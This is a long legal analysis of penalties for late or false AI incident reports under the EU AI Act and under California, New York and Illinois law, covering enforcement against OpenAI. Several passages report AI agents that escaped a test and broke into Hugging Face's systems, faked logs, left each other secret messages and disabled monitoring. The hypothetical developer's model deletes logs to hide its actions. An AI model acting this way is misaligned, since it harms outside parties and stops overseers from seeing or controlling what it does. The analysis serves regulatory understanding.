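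The Commission is unlikely to ban a model over a late form, because EU law requires its measures to be proportionate. But misreporting could help it act quickly against a model it considered dangerous. Under the implementing regulation, the Commission can order interim measures before opening proceedings, including keeping a model off the market, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and an apparent infringement of the Act. If a model posed such a risk, a missing notice could serve as the infringement. The first company to receive such an order would probably challenge it on the ground that Article 101 authorizes procedural rules and does not mention interim bans.

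### What signing the Code of Practice changes

Signing the Code of Practice does not protect a developer from fines or, as the Future of Life Institute points out, create a legal presumption that the developer complies with the Act. It mainly changes how the Commission supervises the company. The Commission has said it will focus on whether signatories follow the Code and will give them more trust. According to Christoph, companies that have not signed can expect more information requests and will have to explain their methods in more detail.

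Signatories may also receive smaller fines, because Article 101 requires the Commission to take commitments under the Code into account when setting the amount. Presumably this is meant to help companies that tried to keep their commitments, so a company that signed the Code and then ignored it would have a weaker claim to leniency.

The Code also makes lateness easier to prove. The Act requires only that companies report "without undue delay", but signatories to the Code agree to fixed deadlines, such as five days for a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model. Because the Code is voluntary, missing a deadline is not a separate ground for a fine. But a company that had agreed to report within five days would find it harder to argue that a report made after thirty days was not unduly delayed.

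Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the Code, but Meta has not, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains the incident deadlines.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The powers the Commission gained on August 2, 2026 do not yet reach every model. Wilson Sonsini notes that providers of models on the EU market before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply. The AI Office had played down the change before the start date. *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, from the European Commission, described "technical compliance dialogues" with developers as the office's first choice and reserved formal powers for cases where talking was not enough.

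The AI Office used a formal power within about three weeks. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, a December 2026 analysis by the lawyer Mätzler, reports that the office sent its first requests on August 24 under the title "Simple request for information". That wording resembles a term from EU competition procedure, under which a company can be fined for answering a simple request misleadingly but not for leaving it unanswered.

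*AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received information requests, according to a Commission spokesman. The Commission did not name them. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that they included some developers of the "most advanced" models. Others received no request because the Commission was already in close contact with them. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral did not immediately reply when Euractiv asked whether they had received one.

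The safety questions, as Virkkunen described them, covered four topics:

- how developers stop people, or an AI, from stealing a model, including through the physical security of their buildings;
- how much access they give to outside evaluators;
- what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders;
- how they monitor the use of a model after its release.

The Commission also asked about copyright, partly to follow up on missing reports. Virkkunen said it had contacted developers that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered its informal questions. Euractiv gives the figure of more than 30 companies for the copyright requests alone, while Borak gives it for all the requests, so it is unclear how many companies had to answer the safety questions.

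These requests were a preliminary step before any formal investigation, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). Axios' *Europe's AI Act gets real* (2026) reported that, as of the end of August, the AI Office had not pursued any company for misconduct. The Commission took a harder tone on September 11, when its spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time" for developers to get their house in order, and that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". According to Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026), this was the first time the Commission had publicly raised a recall in connection with specific incidents.

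As of early December 2026, the Commission appears not to have opened formal proceedings or imposed a fine under Article 101. That is not surprising four months into enforcement. The Commission opened its first Digital Services Act case, against the social network X, in December 2023 and took two years to impose a fine of €120 million.

Some campaigners wanted a faster start. Before the powers took effect, researchers and civil-society groups urged the Commission to use them "with confidence and resolve". Chloé Touzet of the nonprofit SaferAI, one of the organizers, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably "set the tone for years". The Commission also has a political reason for caution. When it announced an €890 million fine against Google under another digital law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened it with serious consequences.

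### Incidents that developers may not have to report

A developer can be punished for a late report only if the Act required that report. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a cybersecurity test and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI told the AI Office and the public. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Act required OpenAI to report this incident, but may not require developers to report future ones.

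The definition of a serious incident shows how that could happen. As DLA Piper (2025) quotes it, the incident must lead, directly or indirectly, to at least one of these results:

- a death, or serious harm to someone's health;
- a "serious and irreversible" disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

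The July incident caused harm outside OpenAI because it affected another company's systems. If OpenAI's staff had stopped the models a few minutes before they reached Hugging Face, the escape would have been almost as alarming, but it probably would not have met the definition. A power grid shutdown that engineers repaired the next day might not meet it either, because the disruption was reversible. DLA Piper notes that the Act leaves many of the definition's terms vague or undefined, and that industry has criticized this.

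The EU definition of a serious incident can also leave out deception by a model, which California's law covers. Tarn had to report its log-deleting model in California, although the model hurt nobody and damaged nothing outside the company. In the EU, Tarn could plausibly argue that no serious incident had occurred.

It is also unclear whether the Act covers models that a developer has not released. According to the Future of Life Institute, the Act applies to providers that place a model on the EU market. If a new model caused an accident while a company was using it only inside its California offices, the company could argue that the Act did not yet apply. The argument would be weaker if the harm occurred in Europe, or if the company were about to release the model there.

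The Commission has tried to make companies less afraid to report in doubtful cases. Its reporting template states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. This may reassure a cautious company, but it does not create a duty to report incidents that the definition leaves out.

The Commission can partly make up for a narrow definition by requesting information under Article 91. A request may cover any information necessary to assess compliance, and near misses are relevant to whether a developer is managing its risks properly. If the AI Office asked Tarn about near misses, Tarn would have to answer truthfully or risk a fine of up to 3% of its turnover. But the reporting rule would not require Tarn to disclose a near miss unprompted.

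## What penalties do California, New York and Illinois set?

The three states cap their penalties at fixed dollar amounts, unlike the EU. California's maximum is $1 million per violation. New York and Illinois allow up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. None of the three penalty clauses defines a "violation", so it is unclear how much a developer could owe for a single badly handled incident.

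### California's penalty clause

The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* is two sentences long. It makes a large frontier developer liable if the developer:

- fails to publish or transmit a "compliant document" that SB 53 requires;
- makes a false or misleading statement that SB 53 bans;
- fails to report a critical safety incident as required;
- fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework.

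The amount must depend on the severity of the violation. There is no minimum and no list of factors for the judge to consider, unlike in the EU's Article 101. The judge would probably look at how dangerous the incident was, how long the delay lasted and whether anyone meant to hide something.

The clause doesn't mention intent or negligence. If Tarn, the invented developer, misses the 15-day deadline because its compliance officer is in hospital, it has still failed to report as required. The excuse should reduce the penalty, perhaps to almost nothing, but it is not a defense. The European Commission, by contrast, must find that a provider was at least negligent.

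Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty. The Office of Emergency Services receives the reports but can't fine anyone for filing them late. SB 53 sets no time limit for suing, so California's general one-year limit on state suits for statutory penalties may apply. A developer that had hidden an incident for two years could then argue that the state was too late. The state would reply that the year should start only when officials could have found out about the incident, but it is uncertain whether a court would agree.

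### False statements and the good-faith exception

Section 22757.12(e) of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) bans false statements about catastrophic risk and framework compliance. The ban also applies outside official reports, so a false statement in a blog post or an interview could break the law. It covers only those two subjects, so a lie about a model's effect on privacy would not normally violate it.

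The good-faith exception also requires that the statement was reasonable. Suppose Tarn announces that its newest model has never hidden its actions from staff. If the executive who approved the announcement had read about the deleted logs, Tarn did not act in good faith. If the executive believed the announcement without asking the engineers, Tarn may have acted in good faith, but the statement probably wasn't reasonable. The exception would protect Tarn if its engineers had searched the logs properly, found nothing, and discovered the deletions only later.

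The reasonableness requirement makes it harder for a company to benefit from keeping its executives ignorant, a weakness of the federal law on lying. SB 53 does not specify who must prove good faith, but in civil cases the party relying on an exception usually has to prove it, so Tarn would need records of what it checked before it spoke.

The exception does not cover late or missing documents. If Tarn's lawyers reasonably but wrongly decide that an incident is not reportable, Tarn can't use the exception to excuse its failure to report. It could argue that it had not "discovered" a critical safety incident until it understood that the event was one. If that argument fails, its honest mistake is relevant only to the size of the penalty.

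A commenter on the LessWrong post *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* worried that the ban would make companies say less, arguing that their safest course would be to avoid talking about catastrophic risk at all. The concern is fair for interviews and voluntary essays, where a company faces no penalty for silence. It applies less to the required documents, because a large developer's transparency report doesn't comply if it leaves out the developer's risk assessments.

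### Duties without a penalty for smaller developers

SB 53 bans smaller frontier developers from making false statements about catastrophic risk, but its penalty clause does not cover them. A smaller company that lied about a dangerous model or failed to file a required report would break the law without owing any penalty under it.

The size test uses revenue from the preceding calendar year, so a fast-growing company can pass the $500 million threshold before the penalties apply to it. If Tarn earned $400 million in 2026 and earns $3 billion in 2027, the penalty clause would not cover it until January 2028, unless its affiliates' revenue brought the 2026 total over $500 million.

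Late amendments widened this gap by raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a September 2025 hearing. The stated reason in the bill's findings is to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups objected that small companies can also build risky models, citing the Chinese developer DeepSeek, and wanted the law to focus on the model's risk instead of the company's size.

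The state might be able to sue a small developer under California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets public prosecutors seek a court order to stop unlawful business practices and recover up to $2,500 per violation. SB 53 preserves remedies under existing law, which would help the state. The developer would argue that the Legislature chose to leave companies of its size out of the penalty clause, and that prosecutors can't use a general law to penalize them anyway.

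### What counts as one violation in California

Suppose Tarn discovers its log-deleting model on March 2 and must report it by March 17. It reports on April 16, 30 days late. That spring it also produces two misleading documents, a public transparency report on a new model and a quarterly risk summary for the Office of Emergency Services. Each contains three separate false statements about the deletions, all of them material and knowingly false. The maximum penalty depends on how a court counts:

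- *Per document.* The late incident report and the two misleading documents make three violations, for a maximum of $3 million.
- *Per statement.* The late report and the six false statements make seven violations, for a maximum of $7 million.
- *Per day.* The 30 days of delay and the two misleading documents make 32 violations, for a maximum of $32 million.

The text gives little support for counting each day of delay as a separate violation. It penalizes a developer that "fails to report an incident", and Tarn failed to report one incident on time. Legislators who want a penalty to grow daily usually write that into the law, as New York and Illinois did for another duty in their own AI laws. The length of the delay should instead affect the severity of the single violation.

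It is less clear whether to count violations by document or by statement. The clause penalizes failing to publish or transmit "a compliant document", which suggests one violation for each document. But it separately penalizes a developer that "makes a statement" in breach of the ban, which suggests one for each false statement. Tarn's documents were defective because they contained false statements, so counting the seven statements seems most natural. Tarn would argue that three sentences about the same deletions amount to one misleading account, and a court might well agree if they merely repeated each other.

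The Attorney General could try to count more violations by applying several parts of the clause at once. Treating the two documents as noncompliant, in addition to counting their six false statements and the late report, would make nine violations. Tarn's framework must also describe how Tarn responds to critical safety incidents. If the framework promised to report them on time, the late report would breach it too, bringing the total to ten violations and the maximum penalty to $10 million. SB 53 does not address overlapping violations, and judges are often reluctant to punish the same act twice.

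California courts have counted violations broadly in consumer cases. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), a state appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties for deceptive marketing of pelvic mesh implants, with each misleading communication counted as a separate violation. The consumer laws in that case capped penalties at $2,500 per violation, so the total depended on a very large number of violations. A court might be less willing to count this way when the cap is $1 million per violation, but the case gives the Attorney General a precedent for counting each communication, rather than each campaign, as a violation. The counting rules may matter in California's suit against OpenAI, which the next section covers.

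### New York's higher cap for later violations

The New York State Senate's *Section 1427* covers the same four breaches by large developers, leaves enforcement to the state's Attorney General and rules out private lawsuits over violations of the act. The New York State Senate's *Section 1421* contains a ban on false statements and a good-faith exception that are almost identical to California's.

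New York requires a developer's framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each required topic, while California requires only a description of how the developer "approaches" it. A framework full of general promises might therefore comply with California's law but not New York's.

Because New York's cap is higher for later violations, the way violations are counted has a larger effect on the maximum penalty. If Tarn's late report and two misleading documents count as three violations, the maximum is $1 million for the first plus $3 million for each of the other two, or $7 million. Counting each false statement separately raises it to $19 million, and counting each day of delay raises it to $94 million.

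Those totals assume that the $3 million cap applies to the second violation in the same case. Section 1427 refers only to a "subsequent violation" and doesn't require an earlier judgment, so the state could argue that any violation after the first qualifies. Tarn would reply that legislators normally set higher penalties for repeat offenders to punish those who ignored an earlier penalty. If a court agreed, the maximum would be $1 million for each violation in Tarn's first case, and the total would match California's.

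The argument for counting each day of delay as a separate violation is even weaker in New York than in California, because the New York law sets a daily penalty elsewhere. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1428*, a large developer that operates in the state without a current disclosure statement may owe $1,000 for each day it fails to file one. The same daily penalty applies if it fails to correct false information in the statement. A court would probably infer that legislators chose not to set a daily penalty for late incident reports.

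At $1,000 a day, a developer would owe $365,000 for a full year without a disclosure statement. This charge comes on top of any other penalty under the law. A disclosure statement is arguably a "compliant document required to be published or transmitted", so the Attorney General could also try to recover up to $1 million for the same missing statement.

### The Department of Financial Services

New York splits enforcement between two agencies. A new office inside the Department of Financial Services, which regulates the state's banks and insurers, administers the law and reports to the department's superintendent, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. The office receives incident reports, risk summaries and disclosure statements, and bills large developers for the cost of running the system. It can impose the daily charge itself,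 but only the Attorney General can seek the million-dollar penalties.

So the agency most likely to notice a late report can't seek the main penalty for it. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422*, the office must consider sending incident reports and risk summaries to the Attorney General, but it doesn't have to send them. A developer on good terms with the office might hope to settle a missed deadline with it directly. Illinois avoids this problem for incident reports by requiring developers to send them to its Attorney General as well as to its emergency agency.

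The office can also make rules to carry out the law. The New York State Senate's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429* lets it consider additional reporting requirements, such as information about what happened after an incident. It could use this power to clarify when the 72-hour deadline starts, which the law leaves unclear. If it required new documents, failing to file them would arguably carry the same penalties as failing to file those already required, though a developer could argue that only the legislature can create a new million-dollar offense.

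### Illinois's penalties and audit duty

Illinois legislators passed SB 315 by 52 votes to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. The statute sets the same penalties as New York's, up to $1 million for the first violation and up to $3 million for each subsequent one. It also has the same good-faith exception and $1,000 daily charge for a missing disclosure statement, and likewise gives no private right to sue. Tarn's maximum would be the same as in New York under each way of counting, and the same dispute about what "subsequent" means would apply.

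The penalty money goes to a fund for Attorney General's office projects, according to the text from the Illinois General Assembly. This could give the office a modest reason to bring cases that would otherwise hardly be worth the cost of litigation.

In Illinois, failing to have an independent audit is a fifth breach. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) note in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that California and New York have no such requirement. Large developers must hire an auditor every year to check whether they have complied with the law's transparency rules. This requirement begins on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later.

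To keep the auditor independent, the statute bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. The auditor must receive all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The audit report must describe any material deviations from the rules and assess the developer's internal controls, and the lead auditor must sign it.

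The developer has 30 days after receiving the report to publish a summary and a redacted copy, and to send the redacted copy to both state agencies. If Tarn commissioned an audit and then withheld the report, it would have failed to publish a required document. If it never commissioned an audit, it would have no report to publish, so it would probably have committed only one violation that year. The maximum penalty for skipping the audit could therefore be no higher than the maximum for withholding a bad report. The statute sets no penalty for an auditor who signs a false report.

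Illinois's rules on incident reports, disclosure statements and false statements have no 2028 start date, so they apply from January 1, 2027, a year before the audits begin. Illinois won't require developers to publish and follow a framework until 2028, but large developers already have frameworks because California requires them, and Illinois defines a framework simply as a set of documented protocols. A developer that lied in 2027 about following its California framework could therefore plausibly owe a penalty in Illinois for the lie.

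### How the amounts fell

California's first attempt to regulate frontier models, SB 1047 in 2024, would have set its main penalties at up to 10% of what a developer spent on computing to train the model, and up to 30% for a repeat offense. For a model that cost $1 billion in computing, the limits would have been $100 million and $300 million. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, these penalties would have applied when a model caused harm, such as death or property damage, or posed an imminent risk to public safety, so a late form alone would not have triggered them.

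Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, mainly because it singled out large, expensive models regardless of how people used them. He did not object to heavy penalties, and wrote that "severe consequences for bad actors must be clear and enforceable".

| Bill | Maximum for a first violation | Maximum for later violations | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California, 2024) | 10% of the cost of training compute | 30% of the cost of training compute | Vetoed |
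| SB 53, July 2025 amendments | $10,000, $100,000 or $1 million, depending on knowledge and danger | $10,000, $100,000 or $10 million | Replaced in September 2025 |
| SB 53, final version | $1 million | $1 million | In force since January 2026 |
| RAISE Act, as first passed in 2025 | $10 million | $30 million | Replaced in March 2026 |
| RAISE Act, final version | $1 million | $3 million | In force from January 2027 |
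| SB 315 (Illinois, 2026) | $1 million | $3 million | In force from January 2027 |

The cut from $10 million to $1 million that accounts of SB 53 often describe applies to the highest penalty and is misleading for most reporting failures. The July amendments, set out in an earlier analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, had three penalty levels. The maximum was $10,000 for an unknowing violation that put nobody in danger, such as publishing a report late by mistake, and $100,000 for a violation that was either knowing or dangerous, but not both. Only a knowing violation that created a material risk of death, serious injury or catastrophe could cost $1 million, or $10 million for a repeat violation.

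The July version also let companies correct small mistakes. For a first violation at the lowest level, the developer would have had 30 days after notice from the Attorney General to fix it, and filing a late document would have counted as a complete cure. A developer that innocently filed a harmless report 30 days late would have owed nothing under that version, but could owe up to $1 million under the final law. The September amendments cut the maximum penalty for the worst repeat offenders by 90% but raised the maximum for an innocent late filing a hundredfold.

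The committee's September analysis presents the lower maximum as one of several changes to address opponents' concerns. Legislators also dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and added the good-faith exception. The Chamber of Commerce and the two trade groups, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet, still objected, calling $1 million excessive for a "possible paperwork error" and asking for at least 60 days to correct violations. They also complained that the 15-day reporting deadline was inflexible, since a company might not know all the facts by then.

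Their complaint about paperwork was partly justified. The final law lacks the July version's right to cure and its lower maximum for innocent mistakes. But $1 million is the most a judge can impose, and a judge who must consider severity would have little reason to come close to that for a missing web address. SB 53 also lets developers amend an incident report as they learn more, which reduces much of the worry about incomplete facts.

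The case for higher penalties is that a report is of little use if nobody holds the company to it. In July the committee had argued, mainly in support of audits, that transparency is meaningful only with "a clear standard of accountability". It compared unchecked developers to students grading their own exams. SB 53's three sponsors, all advocacy groups, continued to back the bill after the cuts. The committee warned that some advocates might not have had time to update their positions, so its list of supporters is weak evidence of what they thought of the new penalty amount.

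Anthropic supported the bill. In the part of its letter that the committee quotes, it wrote that companies would have to keep their public commitments "or face monetary penalties", but did not discuss how large the penalties should be. It argued that developers might otherwise weaken their own safety and disclosure programs to compete.

New York's penalties fell by the same 90%. The legislature passed the RAISE Act with maximum penalties of $10 million and $30 million, but the March 2026 amendment replaced that text with a version modeled on California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul had already agreed on the changes with legislators when she signed the original act in December 2025, and she presented it as building on California's law to create a common benchmark for leading technology states. A shared standard simplifies compliance for companies that operate in both states, but it does not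 by itself explain the lower penalties, because two states can require the same reports and set different penalties for missing them.

### The federal challenge to state AI laws

In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which aims to override such laws. The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025) reported that California had the most to lose because it had enacted more AI regulations since 2016 than any other state.

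The order directed the Justice Department to create a task force to sue states over their AI laws. It directed the Commerce Department to identify burdensome state laws, including any that might unconstitutionally force developers to disclose or report information. It also directed the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard that would override conflicting state rules. That last instruction is the most direct threat to the penalties for misreporting, though it is doubtful that Congress gave a communications regulator power over AI models.

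An executive order can't cancel a state law. The federal government can do that only through an act of Congress, a valid rule from an agency with the necessary authority, or a court ruling that the law is unconstitutional. Until one of these happens, a developer that stops reporting because of the order still risks the state penalties.

Challengers could argue in court that California is regulating the whole country's AI industry. The Supreme Court weakened that argument in *National Pork Producers* (2023), when it upheld a California law on pork that mostly affected farmers in other states. A free-speech argument looks more promising. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court held that California had probably violated the First Amendment by making social media companies report how they define and moderate categories such as hate speech.

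California could answer that those reports forced companies to take positions on controversial subjects, whereas an incident report mostly states facts about a model. That argument is weaker for the published frameworks, which contain more of a company's own opinions about risk. SB 53 is severable, so if a court struck down one part, the rest would survive. California could therefore still penalize a late incident report even if it lost the power to penalize a missing framework.

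Congress could weaken the penalties more than a lawsuit could. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* describes a bipartisan draft that would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. The draft would also bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models". SB 53 expressly gives way to federal law that overrides it, so California could not rely on its own statute to resist.

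A three-year ban on enforcement could also prevent lawsuits after it ended. If California's one-year deadline for suing kept running during the ban, the Attorney General could no longer sue over violations that occurred before the ban or during most of it. Congress could prevent this by pausing the deadline or by setting its own penalties for violating the federal disclosure duty.

The state laws also allow for a federal standard on incident reporting. California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law or guidance document whose reporting rules are at least as strict as the state's. New York and Illinois have similar provisions, though Illinois also requires the federal standard to include independent audits. A developer could then choose to follow the federal standard, but failing to meet it would violate state law. Failing to meet the terms of a voluntary federal reporting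 program could therefore carry a state penalty of $1 million or more.

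## What happened when a developer was accused of breaking California's law?

In 2026 a watchdog group twice accused OpenAI of violating SB 53. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued the company after its models attacked another firm, but his suit relies on much older laws. As of early December, no court had ruled on any of these accusations.

### The February dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, made its first accusation in February, a few weeks after SB 53 took effect. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and rated its cybersecurity capability "High". According to the Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, that rating should have triggered safeguards against misalignment (a model acting against its developer's intentions) under OpenAI's main safety policy, the Preparedness Framework.

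OpenAI replied that the group had misread the policy, Fortune (2026) reported. It conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" but had tried to clarify it in the safety report published with the model. OpenAI said the extra safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cyber risk with the ability to work independently for long periods, an ability it believed this model lacked.

SB 53 penalizes a large developer for not complying with its own framework, so whether a company broke the law can depend on what it meant. If OpenAI's February statement only explained the existing rule, the company probably complied. If the statement materially changed a rule in its SB 53 framework, OpenAI had to publish the modified framework and a justification within 30 days. The statute gives judges no guidance on ambiguous frameworks. Courts often read an unclear contract against the party that drafted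 it, but they tend to read penalty laws in favor of the defendant. The state has not announced any action over the release, so no judge has had to choose between these approaches.

### Why officials did not consider the July attack reportable

On July 21, OpenAI announced that its models had escaped from a cybersecurity test and broken into Hugging Face's systems. SB 53 requires a report to the Office of Emergency Services, and a public announcement does not count as one. But Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at that office, told a legislative hearing on August 10 that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local.

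Snow's quoted remarks don't identify the missing element. The California Legislature's definition of a critical safety incident makes it fairly easy to work out.

| Type of critical safety incident | What fits the July attack | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Tampering with a frontier model's weights, or unauthorized access to or theft of them, resulting in death or injury | Very little | Death or injury |
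| Harm from a catastrophic risk | An unsupervised cyberattack, which is on the law's list of dangerous conduct | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage |
| Loss of control causing death or injury | OpenAI lost control of its models | Death or injury |
| Deception of the developer to get around its controls or monitoring | Agents faked parts of their activity logs | Arguably, a materially increased catastrophic risk |

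Snow's conclusion seems correct for the first three types. The known damage was far below $1 billion. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that Hugging Face found the intruders had accessed five customer datasets but had not affected its other customer-facing models and datasets. Even if an escaped model destroyed $900 million of another company's data, the law would not require the developer to report it as a loss of control or as a catastrophe if nobody was injured.

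Deception is harder to judge. Mission Local, drawing on a report by the research nonprofit METR, describes agents that left each other secret messages and faked parts of their logs. That looks like deception aimed at OpenAI's monitoring. It happened during a test, but the law excludes only an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI was testing the models' cybersecurity skills, and such a test isn't usually designed to make a model fake its logs.

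The state's better argument is probably that the deception did not demonstrate a "materially increased catastrophic risk". Critics could answer that hundreds of agents attacking an outside company on their own initiative does demonstrate such a risk. Snow's opinion does not bind a court, but the Attorney General would be in an awkward position seeking a penalty for a missing report when the agency that receives the reports has told legislators that none was due.

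Legislators deliberately narrowed the incident definition. The California Assembly committee's analysis of the September 2025 amendments lists a change that limited some categories of incident to those that actually cause harm. The San Francisco Public Press covered the final bill under the heading "Hacking of code: no harm, no need to report". The law's whistleblower section kept a wider definition, which also includes theft of model weights that causes only property damage.

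After the attack, the Office of Emergency Services defended the narrow threshold, telling Mission Local that the law was never meant to require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, believed SB 1047 would have covered the attack. OpenAI had opposed that bill, but in August it asked California to strengthen SB 53, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

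A later disclosure may fit the deception category better. According to Boone (2026) in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI reported in the fall that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. If this happened during ordinary work, the exclusion for evaluations would not apply, but the state would still have to show deception and a materially increased catastrophic risk.

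Outsiders can't easily check whether OpenAI reported this to the state, because SB 53 exempts incident reports from the public records law. Starting January 1, 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must give the Legislature and the governor an annual, anonymized summary of the incidents it has reviewed.

### The missing risk tiers

A developer can break its own framework even when no reportable incident occurs. In late July, Nolan (2026) reported in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has crossed its own red lines* that the models in the attack might have reached a level of danger at which OpenAI's policies required it to pause their development.

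Which policy contained that promise matters because OpenAI had two. In May it had published its *Frontier Governance Framework* and designated it as the framework SB 53 requires. It kept the older Preparedness Framework as its own approach to the most serious risks. SB 53's penalty for breaking a framework may therefore not cover a promise that appears only in the older policy. A misleading statement about keeping that promise could still violate the separate ban on false statements.

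The Midas Project based its next accusation on the newer document. On September 14, Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that the group had accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times. The accusation concerned the releases of a GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July, and GPT-6 Astra in September.

OpenAI's new framework defines three tiers for each of three risks: cyber offense; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; and loss of control. It also covers harmful manipulation, but without tiers, and OpenAI calls its approach to that risk exploratory. None of the system cards (the safety reports that accompany new models) gave a tier for any of these risks. OpenAI had instead rated the models under its Preparedness Framework, which, according to the Midas Project, includes no assessment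 of loss of control.

OpenAI told Fortune it was "confident" in its compliance. It described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach and said the newer document explains how its practices line up with regulation.

SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its own framework, and to include in each new model's transparency report a summary of the catastrophic risk assessments it conducted under that framework, along with their results. The law doesn't mention risk tiers, so The Midas Project's claim has to allege a breach of one of these duties.

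OpenAI's cautious wording helps it on the duty to follow the framework. The company wrote that it estimates risks using tiers "where appropriate and practicable" and called most of its loss-of-control tiers exploratory. In its passages on risk assessment, it does not promise to publish a tier. But some of its other commitments are firmer. OpenAI wrote that it currently estimates the severity and probability of loss-of-control harms, and that it reviews the tiers in each category before accepting the remaining risk. It is hard to see how it could have carried out that review if it never assigned the tiers.

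The Midas Project has a stronger case on the transparency report. If OpenAI assessed GPT-6 Astra for loss of control, as its framework indicates, SB 53 required it to publish a summary of the assessment and the result, whatever label it used. If OpenAI did not do this assessment, it had nothing to summarize, but it had probably violated its own framework.

OpenAI could escape this dilemma by showing that its system cards already contained the assessment under another name. That is plausible for cyber and biological risks, since OpenAI says the new framework applies relevant parts of the Preparedness approach. It is less convincing for loss of control, because the 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework tracks AI self-improvement, while the new framework also covers other ways of losing control of a model.

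The claim is weakest on harmful manipulation, since OpenAI had no tiers to publish for it. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk covers help with weapons, unsupervised cyberattacks and certain serious crimes, and models that evade control. It doesn't include influencing public opinion, so a transparency report can leave that out.

The number of violations is also debatable. A developer owes a transparency report when it deploys a new or substantially modified model, but giving outsiders access mainly for evaluation does not count as deployment. If OpenAI offered the June preview mainly for evaluation, it might have owed only two reports. The maximum penalty for three violations would be $3 million, which the Attorney General could seek but the Midas Project could not.

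### From the subpoena to the lawsuit

In September, California Attorney General Bonta announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack. On September 24, he joined a letter from 25 attorneys general urging Congress to regulate AI, and his office's statement named SB 53 among the laws under which California was working to hold developers accountable. He served a subpoena on September 30 as part of a wider inquiry into OpenAI's cybersecurity incidents, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

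In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Bonta alleges that OpenAI gave him very little, describing its response as public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. He also alleges that OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI did acknowledge to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to Xinhua, it had publicly disclosed 27 such incidents.

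OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone that the company had engaged constructively with the Attorney General's office and would continue to do so.

If a company withholds subpoenaed documents, the Attorney General can ask a judge to enforce the subpoena. A lawsuit also gives the state a way to get information, because each side can demand documents from the other and question witnesses under oath.

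Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court on November 16. He alleges, but has not yet proved, that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous without adequate safeguards, missed or ignored signs that the models had escaped, broke its internal policies and misled the public about its controls.

Some of these allegations resemble breaches of SB 53, which penalizes misleading statements about catastrophic risk and failure to follow a framework. But the complaint's caption cites only the Unfair Competition Law and a public nuisance statute, section 3494 of the Civil Code. Bonta does not mention SB 53 in the complaint's introduction or in his announcement of the suit (the California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026)). The news accounts by Boone and Xinhua describe no claim for an SB 53 penalty.

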